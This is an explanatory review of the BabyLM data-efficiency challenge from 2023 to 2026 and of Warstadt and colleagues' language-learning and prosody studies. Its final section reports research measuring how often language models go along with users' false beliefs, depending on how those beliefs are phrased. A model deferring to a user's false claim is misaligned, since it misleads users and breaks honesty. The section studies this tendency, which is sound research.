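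ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both Strict and Strict-Small. The table compares its Strict version with the best baseline and with two models trained on far more text.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE tasks | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
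| RoBERTa | about 30 billion words | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Best baseline (OPT-125M) | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

ELC-BERT's victory over Llama 2 means less than it seems to. Its lead on MSGS, which had a 20% weight, added 0.042 points to its overall score. This is more than its total lead of 0.03, so Llama 2 would have come out slightly ahead without MSGS. The test conditions also differed. Entrants fine-tuned their models on labelled examples of each GLUE task, whereas the organizers gave Llama 2 only a few examples in its prompt because they lacked the computing power to fine-tune it. On BLiMP, Llama 2 predicted each word from the words before it, while ELC-BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words like BERT, could use the words on both sides.

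RoBERTa offers a fairer comparison because it is the same kind of network and was tested in the same way. ELC-BERT scored within 2 points of RoBERTa on BLiMP and within 1 point on the GLUE tasks, after training on about one three-hundredth as much text. Its BLiMP score was also less than 4 points below individual human accuracy, although the organizers had removed test sentences containing words that were rare in the small training set.

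### Why ELC-BERT won

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each of which normally takes the output of the layer below as its input. In ELC-BERT ("Every Layer Counts BERT"), each layer instead receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all the layers below. Charpentier and Samuel added this feature to LTG-BERT, an existing design that combines four earlier changes to the transformer. One of these represents a word's position separately from its content, which might make it easier to learn abstract roles such as "subject".

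They also trained for an unusually long time. The Strict model went through its text more than 450 times and the Strict-Small model more than 2,000 times, far more repetition than a child gets. In total, the Strict model processed about 45 billion words, roughly as many as BERT.

To find out which of these things mattered, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, retrained ELC-BERT and plain LTG-BERT with only 20 passes. The scores dropped slightly, to about the level of the other leading entries. The two designs did equally well, so the feature that gave ELC-BERT its name made no clear difference. Wilcox and colleagues credit the win to LTG-BERT's four adjustments, but their own experiment found no advantage for that design once training time was equal. The extra passes are a better explanation of the winning margin, though 20 passes gave most of the benefit.

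The most popular idea in the competition was curriculum learning, or presenting the text in order of difficulty, as parents and schools roughly do. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried it, ranking sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how poorly a model predicted them. Most saw no consistent improvement. One team won an award for a systematic study that varied the vocabulary, the measure of difficulty and the training task, and found no version that helped consistently. Jeffrey Elman had argued in 1993 that networks learn complex sentences better if they start with simple ones. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut failed to find this benefit in 1999, and the BabyLM results support their finding.

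Other ways of rearranging the text worked better. Contextualizer, which won the Loose track, recombined chunks of text from different sources 40 times, so that the same passage appeared in many contexts. It scored 0.73 overall.

### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

In 2024 the organizers let entrants in the text-only tracks assemble their own training text and added a track for models that learn from text and images. They also increased CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, from 5% to 29% of the text they supplied. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the best entry was a hybrid called GPT-BERT, again by Charpentier and Samuel.

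GPT predicts the next word, while BERT fills in hidden words. These tasks usually require separate models because the answers come out at different positions. GPT-BERT always gives its prediction one position early, so a single network can be trained on both tasks. If the fifth word is hidden, the answer appears at the fourth position, where a next-word predictor would put it. GPT-BERT scored 86% on BLiMP with 100 million words of training data and 81% with 10 million.

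No entry in the image track beat the organizers' baselines, so that track had no winner. Across the competition, scores rose with the amount of computation used in training. The contest was meant to reward efficient learning on a university budget, so in 2025 the organizers limited the total number of words a model could process, counting repetitions. The limit was 100 million for Strict-Small and 1 billion for the other tracks, equal to ten passes through a training text of the maximum size. Warstadt again compiled the training text that year and reviewed papers, but others did most of the organizing.

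The 2025 round also introduced an interaction track, in which a model (the student) could learn from a larger one (the teacher). The teacher could correct or grade what the student wrote, but could not reveal its internal workings or the probabilities it gave to words. In the winning entry, the student continued a story, Llama graded the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity, and the student was trained to earn better grades. The entry scored 54.4 on the language tasks, compared with 54.1 for the organizers' own baseline for the track, in which the teacher rewrote the student's sentences. The organizers concede in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) that learning from a teacher did not yet work as well as training on text alone.

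The organizers retrained GPT-BERT within the new limit as a baseline for the Strict track, where its best version scored 63.0 on the language tasks, against 58.4 for the winning entry. Its strength, unlike ELC-BERT's, evidently didn't depend on hundreds of passes. In Strict-Small, the winner, which concentrated on hiding the words it predicted least well, scored 58.3, against 57.3 for the best baseline.

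The link between computation and scores was also much weaker than in 2024. Charpentier and colleagues infer that some methods are better for reasons other than computation. That may be true, but a limit on training also makes entrants' computation more similar, which would weaken the link by itself.

### 2026 and languages other than English

The first three rounds used only English, which limits what they can show about the human ability to learn any language. Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues collected child-appropriate text in 45 languages for *BabyBabelLM* (2026), whose last two authors are Warstadt and Choshen. They aimed for the equivalent of 100 million English words in each language, but many languages fall well short. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, describe three tiers of 100 million, 10 million and 1 million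 words.

The fourth round uses part of this collection for a new multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese. The organizers adjust the word counts because the same content takes more text in some languages than in others. According to the challenge's website, BabyLM (2026), there are no longer separate image and interaction tracks, but entrants in the Strict tracks may use images and feedback from a teacher. The limit of ten passes remains. ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop* (2026) announced "Going beyond English" as the theme of the accompanying workshop, held with the EMNLP conference in Budapest in October.

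No report by the organizers on the 2026 results had been found by early December, so the available scores come from entrants' papers, and the final ranking may differ. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) reported first place in the multilingual track at the time of submission, with 52.4 points against 45.9 for the official baseline. They used Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, to shorten the English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese, then trained their own model on the three versions side by side. Most of the improvement came from this preparation and from joining short fragments into longer passages. The improvement was almost entirely on tasks with fine-tuning. On tests without fine-tuning, the prepared text raised the English score from 57.8 to 59.0 but lowered the Dutch score from 59.9 to 56.5.

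Qwenfant shows how far the challenge's two aims can diverge. Qwen2.5 had learned from far more text than any child hears, and that text doesn't count toward the word budget. Qwen2.5 also removed the "uh"s, repetitions and false starts common in real conversation. The technique may be useful for languages with little text, but it makes the model's success weaker evidence about how children learn language.

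In the Strict track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reported the highest score at the time, 59.5%, on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge where guessing gives 50%. Overall scores from 2026 can't be compared with those from 2023, because the 2026 tests listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) leave out MSGS and add several others. BLiMP has stayed throughout, and the leaderboard's best BLiMP score in May 2026 was about 5 points below GPT-BERT's 2024 score, which was achieved with no limit on passes through the training data.

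### The case for small models

In "Bigger is not always better", Warstadt and the other organizers of the first round argue that large models are poor tools for two kinds of research on human language. One concerns the debate over the poverty of the stimulus. Large models train on too much text for this purpose, and that text may include linguistics articles that discuss the sentences used to test them. Companies often keep the training text secret, so outside researchers can't check.

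The other is the study of reading. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability given what came before. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. People slow down at words with high surprisal. For years, surprisal values from better language models matched human reading times more closely, but those from recent large models match them less well. One likely reason is that these models predict rare words more easily than people do. Oh and Linzen (2026) add that large models remember nearly everything earlier in a text, which human readers do not.

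This second argument is weaker than the first. Predictions taken from the inner layers of large models fit reading data about as well as those of small models, so large models' poorer fit may come more from the final layer than from size itself. Training on little text doesn't guarantee that a model will process sentences as people do, either. One of the award-winning 2023 papers found that BabyLM entries with higher benchmark scores were no better at predicting human sentence processing.

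Wilcox and colleagues compared the 2023 entries' scores on constructions disputed in the poverty of the stimulus debate, such as islands and question formation, with their scores on the rest of BLiMP. They found almost no difference and concluded that networks can learn these constructions from human-scale data. But similar average scores show only that the disputed constructions were no harder for the models than the others.

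### Critics of BabyLM as a model of childhood

Bazin and colleagues reviewed the challenge's best models and several related studies in September 2026, and concluded that such models have not refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. They acknowledge that the organizers never claimed a refutation, though other researchers have cited BabyLM as one. Their best evidence comes from PoSH-Bench, a newer set of minimal pairs that targets the constructions at the centre of the debate. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on it, and training on more text barely improved its near-chance results on question formation. But GPT-2 is a weak learner at this scale. With 100 million words it reached 75% on BLiMP, 11 points below GPT-BERT, so its PoSH-Bench results don't show what the best small models can do.

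The review also questions how childlike the training is. Researchers have not agreed on what mixture of text resembles a child's experience, and successful entrants have often moved further from it. Only about 19% of the training text for GPT-BERT, a 2024 winner, was speech, and the 2025 Strict-Small winner used no speech addressed to children. The Dutch text in the multilingual track contains very little speech. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers never justified their appeal to human memory in defense of repeated passes through the text. That is slightly unfair, since the 2023 findings cite research on how brains replay experiences, but replaying some memories is very different from rereading everything ten times, let alone 450.

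The word limit may be too generous for questions about syntax. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five. At the organizers' rate of 2 to 7 million words a year, a five-year-old has heard 10 to 35 million words, so the Strict track allows roughly three to ten times as much. Strict-Small is the more demanding test. Qwenfant-style help from a large model or a choice of cleaner text would most affect how to interpret a success on that track.

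Their most ambitious claim is that models and children learn in fundamentally different ways. They base it on the finding that replacing Wikipedia with conversations involving children makes little consistent difference to a model's grammar scores. This inference is doubtful. Children may not need speech addressed to them either, since in some societies they hear very little of it, and the benchmarks may not measure what such speech does teach.

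In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) examined what makes a child's input useful. They kept the models the same and varied the text, whereas BabyLM gives most entrants similar text and compares their methods. The text came from transcripts of videos recorded in the homes of 20 English-speaking families with children between 6 and 36 months old. The researchers trained GPT-2 and GPT-BERT models on each family's speech separately, on mixtures of families, and on everything together, about 2.8 million tokens.

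The small GPT-2 averaged 55% on a grammar test limited to words from the transcripts when trained on single families, and 67% when trained on the full set. Guessing would score 50%. It stayed at about 50% on tests of world knowledge and of reasoning about concepts, even with all the data. Children that age know more about the world than the model does, but they also see and touch it, and the recordings capture only a fraction of what they hear.

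Results differed considerably between families, and the amount of speech explained only part of the difference. Features of the vocabulary and of the interaction between speakers also correlated with better scores, broadly in line with what developmental psychologists consider good input for children. If this correlation holds up, models are more sensitive to the quality of a child's input than Bazin and colleagues suggest. The evidence is still thin because the analysis looked for patterns among 175 features using only 25 sets of training text.

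## Experiments on language learning and speech, and the post at UC San Diego, 2023 to 2026

Warstadt is an assistant professor at UC San Diego, with a joint appointment in the Department of Linguistics and the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute. His exact start date is unclear, but a preprint from February 2025 lists both UC San Diego and ETH Zürich as his affiliations.

He leads the LeMN (Learning, Meaning, and Natural Language) Lab, whose members use language models to study why human languages are the way they are, how children acquire them, and how speakers convey information through several channels at once, such as words and tone of voice. They also use linguistics to help models learn from less data. In *I'm recruiting PhD students for 2025!*, Warstadt invited applications through both departments for autumn 2025. The first arrivals listed in the lab's news are Yupei, Hongao and Aditya,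 who joined in September 2025.

Several of the experiments Warstadt published in these years began in Zürich. In his dissertation, he had studied whether a model can learn a rule of grammar at all. In the newer work, he and his colleagues mostly study whether models learn the way people do and what they miss by learning only from text.

### Starting a second language late

People who start a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient than those who start early. Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language, but children can lose theirs completely. Some Korean-born adoptees in France could no longer recognize Korean, though they had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

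Researchers call these patterns critical-period effects and usually attribute them to a loss of plasticity, the brain's capacity to change as it learns. They disagree about whether plasticity declines on an innate biological schedule or because of learning itself. Early simulations suggested that the units of a well-trained neural network settle into extreme states and become hard to change.

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues turned these views into two claims that a model could refute. The strong innate claim is that critical-period effects require innate constraints on learning, so a general-purpose learner that showed the effects would refute it. The strong experiential claim is that successful statistical learning always produces the effects, so a successful learner that didn't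 show them would refute it.

The team trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models from scratch on English paired with German or Finnish. Each language had 600 million tokens of subtitles, books and Wikipedia, and the models trained on each text six times. The training schedules differed in when each language appeared.

| Schedule | Human counterpart | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| English only | A monolingual speaker | Best English of all |
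| Both languages from the start | A child raised bilingually | Second language no better, and often slightly worse, than with a late start |
| One language, then only the other | An emigrant who loses touch with the first language | Good second language, first language almost entirely lost |
| One language, then both | An emigrant who keeps using the first language | First language kept |
| One language, then only the other, with reduced plasticity | An emigrant whose brain has matured | First language partly kept, second language much worse |

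Without the reduction in plasticity, the models showed neither human pattern. Starting the second language late did no harm, and the models lost the first language once training on it stopped. Training for 48 passes per language, which gave the first language more time to become entrenched, didn't change this.

To reduce plasticity, the team used a method called elastic weight consolidation. When the second language begins, training starts to penalize changes to the weights that mattered for the first. In outline, the model now minimizes

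loss = prediction error on the second language + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ\* is its value at the end of first-language training, Fᵢ estimates how much the model's performance in the first language depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team chose a value of λ at which the models ended up about equally good at both languages. With a much stronger penalty, the models kept the first language and learned hardly any of the second.

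These results refute the strong experiential claim, provided the models count as successful learners. That is open to question, because the GPT-2 models trained on two languages scored about 75% on BLiMP, against 89% for people. Another weakness is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The team lowered it during training and reset it when the second language began. Both steps are standard practice, but the reset restores some plasticity, so it may partly explain why no critical period appeared.

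The study offers much weaker evidence for innate maturation. The strong innate claim correctly predicts that models with no maturation will show no critical period. But as Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge, other learners, possibly including humans, might lose plasticity through experience alone. In the reduced-plasticity experiment, a penalty on changing the weights that support one language was almost certain to protect that language and hinder the next. The experiment shows that a single loss of plasticity can produce both effects, but it can't settle whether such a loss comes from biological maturation or from learning.

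### Which words come first, and how fast

Models may differ from children even when learning a first language. Vocabulary can be used to test this because parents have recorded the early words of thousands of children. In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) took 305 words from Wordbank, a database of these reports, and defined a word's age of acquisition as the first month by which at least half the children say it.

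A model never says its first word, so the team needed another sign that it knows one. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen, in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), had tracked a word's average surprisal in places where it really occurs:

σ₊(w) = −(1/M) Σ log q(w | c).

The sum runs over M contexts c that precede the word w in real text, and q is the model's probability for w. A low value means that the model gives the word a high probability where it occurs. But a model that gave "dog" a high probability everywhere would also have a low value for "dog", so Ficarra and colleagues added contexts where the word does not occur, and a mixture of both kinds. For each of these three sets, they measured surprisal in real text, measured it in contexts drawn from the model's own distribution, and compared the model's probabilities with those of the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, which gave nine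 measures in all. They counted a word as learned when its curve levelled off.

They trained GPT-2 models on 29 million tokens of speech to children, on the 100-million-word BabyLM text, and on a 600-million-word mixture. The models' order of learning did not match the children's on any of the nine measures. No correlation was stronger than 0.31 in either direction, and training on speech to children did not bring the models' order closer to the children's.

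On Chang and Bergen's measure, a word's frequency alone explained 61% of the variation in when models trained on the most text learned it, compared with less than 1% for children. Frequency helped somewhat to predict when children learned a word once the analysis accounted for the kind of word. Children tend to learn concrete words early, while the models tended to learn abstract words and function words such as "the" first.

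Some of this mismatch may come from the measures. A curve can level off while the model still predicts a word poorly, and some curves never settled. But Chang and Bergen used a threshold instead and also found that models acquire words very differently from children. A more basic problem is that the models' scores measure prediction, while Wordbank records what children say, and a child limited to one-word utterances has more use for "ball" than for "the".

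Children also learn words at a different pace from models. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) analysed repeated reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to the power κ. Each hour of listening contributes the same amount of learning throughout childhood if κ is 1, and later hours contribute more if κ is higher.

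Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 10.6, a child with a 50% chance of saying a word at 20 months has a 73% chance at 22 months. With κ at 1, the chance would be only 52%. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, κ was about 1, both within a single training run and across models trained on increasing amounts of text.

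This acceleration may help explain the data-efficiency gap, but it doesn't explain the mismatch in order. In Frank's model, a child's growing ability helps with every word equally, so vocabulary grows faster but the order of words stays the same. Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, and that they use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words. His study doesn't test these causes. Standard language models have no counterpart to maturation, and neither did the critical-period models. Parents' reports also reflect how talkative a child has become, which may make the acceleration look steeper than it is.

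### English and Japanese with unusual word orders

Differences in learning speed can also help explain why human languages resemble one another. Languages that put the verb before its object, as in "eat rice", overwhelmingly have prepositions, as in "in Tokyo". Languages that put the verb last, like Japanese, tend to say the equivalent of "Tokyo in". Joseph Greenberg described dozens of such correlations in 1963. One explanation is that languages that order their phrases consistently are easier to learn, but linguists disagree about whether this reflects a bias specific to language or a general preference for simple patterns.

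Warstadt designed an experiment on this question. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues reported it in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025, final version 2026). They took 100 million words of Wikipedia text in each language and made five altered versions, each reversing the order of one pair of elements, such as verb and object or preposition and noun phrase. In the version that moves forms of "be", "She was active in the club" becomes "She active in the club was".

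Using both languages guards against the possibility that a model simply prefers verbs and prepositions to come early in their phrases, which would make altered English harder but altered Japanese easier. The team trained GPT-2 and LTG-BERT, the design behind the 2023 BabyLM winner, three times on every version. They compared each of the ten altered languages with its natural original on several tests, including perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text.

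| Test | Altered languages on which models did significantly worse |
|---|---|
| Perplexity at the end of training | 1 of 10 |
| Perplexity over the whole of training | 5 of 10, all English |
| Choosing the correct order for the reversed pair, over the whole of training | 10 of 10 |
| BLiMP or its Japanese counterpart, over the whole of training | 6 of 10 |

All the models learned the unusual orders well enough to choose them far more often than chance. They generally learned these orders more slowly than the natural ones, but by the end they predicted text in the altered languages about as well as text in the unaltered ones.

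The statistics make this contrast look sharper than it is. Each comparison at the end of training used only six pairs of models, so it could reach significance only if nearly all six differed in the same direction. The other comparisons reused the same models at 12 points in training, which produced many more scores, but those scores are not independent.

Errors in the altered text are a bigger concern. The program that reversed the pairs relied on automatic parsing, and between 55% and 96% of its changes matched an annotator's, depending on which of the ten versions it was producing. Many of the mistakes were small, but a model could learn a language more slowly because its text contained more errors. Xu and colleagues accept that this could explain some or all of their results, but they point out that the models reached similar final perplexity, which suggests the altered text was not much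 harder to predict.

If the finding holds, a learner can favour common word orders without a bias specific to language, since transformers also work well on images and proteins. This would make it more plausible that humans have a general bias, but would not prove it. Languages may also have become consistent because consistency makes communication easier.

Studies of more extreme invented languages have reached different conclusions. In Yang, Aoyama and colleagues' *Anything Goes?*, a small GPT-2 largely separated real languages from impossible ones in tests based on 12 languages. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2026), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, concluded that GPT-2 does not systematically distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. Their conclusion conflicts with the experiments Futrell and Mahowald cite in defence of language models.

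### What the voice adds to the words

All these models learned from text, which leaves out prosody, the pitch, loudness and timing of speech. Since 2023, Warstadt has studied how much information this omits, together with Ethan Wilcox, Tiago Pimentel and Tamar Regev of MIT. Their main tool is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

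H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If half the sentences in a collection are sarcastic, the uncertainty about whether any one of them is sarcastic is 1 bit. If listening to the sentences reduces this to 0.78 bits, the audio carries 0.22 bits of information about sarcasm.

Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, measured how much of the information in prosody is already in the words. They used 585 hours of English audiobooks read by 2,456 speakers and noted each word's loudness, duration, pitch and any pause after it. They trained language models to predict these features from the word alone, from the preceding words, or from the whole passage. The overlap was substantial, and both the preceding and following words contributed to it, but text never fully predicted prosody.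 The overlap may be different in conversation than in reading aloud.

Two studies in 2025 refined this result. In *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context*, Regev and colleagues found that reliably predicting a word's prosody requires the previous three to eight words, and that the prosody shares information with only the next one or two. Wilcox and colleagues compared ten languages and found that text predicts pitch better in tonal languages such as Cantonese, where pitch distinguishes one word from another.

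In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (2025, presented at the ACL conference in 2026), Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues measured how much audio and text each reveal about a particular aspect of meaning, because prosody's overlap with the text does not show what prosody communicates. They trained classifiers based on GPT-2 to predict that aspect from a written sentence, and classifiers based on speech models such as Whisper to predict it from a recording. Each classifier's error gives an estimate of H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the aspect of meaning (Y) that remains given the text or audio (X). Some of the figures below are calculated from the differences and ratios the paper reports.

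| What the classifier predicts | Material | Information in audio (bits) | Information in text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 690 lines from television comedies | 0.22 | about 0.02 |
| Emotion, in ten categories | Podcasts | about 0.5 | 0.05 or less |
| Whether the sentence is a question | Podcasts, with punctuation removed | about 0.65 | about 0.27 |

Audio carried more than ten times as much information as text for sarcasm and emotion, but 2.4 times as much for questions, since English word order already marks most of them. The recording contains the words as well as the prosody, so the team estimated what prosody adds by taking the difference between the audio and text columns.

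The main limit is that each classifier was given only one sentence. "I really love this place!" is ambiguous on its own, but the previous line of dialogue might make the sarcasm obvious in writing. The text figure for sarcasm is also so small that a classifier extracting just 0.02 more bits from the text would roughly halve the tenfold ratio. The team did not test language models larger than GPT-2. The conclusion that prosody adds a lot when context is short is therefore safer than the exact ratio.

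### How users phrase a false belief

Wording also conveys more than a sentence's literal content, as in the presuppositions that IMPPRES tests. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a user expresses a false belief affects how often a language model goes along with it. They replaced each of 3,462 facts with a falsehood, such as "London is the capital of France", and expressed each falsehood in 19 kinds of wording. They ran 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and analysed 16, because the other two had learned too few of the facts.

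After each statement, the team asked the model whether London is the capital of France and, separately, whether Paris is. A model that answered yes and then no had followed the user, while one that answered no and then yes had kept to what it knew. Du and colleagues left out facts the model got wrong without any prompting, and scored each wording by

context-following rate = answers following the user / (answers following the user + answers keeping to the fact).

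Models were most likely to follow statements phrased as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"), commands to remember something, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. They were least likely to follow counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, hedged statements and rhetorical questions. Larger models generally followed the user less than smaller ones, and models tuned to follow instructions usually did so less than untuned ones. However, the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed the user more than the untuned version.

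Some of these differences reflect ordinary understanding of language. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" does not commit the speaker to the claim, so a model has little reason to accept it. A model that answers yes after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be answering within the supposition. The rate therefore reflects both persuasion and correct interpretation of the sentence. Comparing wordings that assert the same thing, such as the formal and informal versions, gives clearer evidence of persuasion.

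The models had at most about 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger systems most people use. Wording also mattered in a different task. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested how well ten models confirm that a user holds a stated belief. Accuracy was 50 points higher for true beliefs than for false ones with the phrase "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt".
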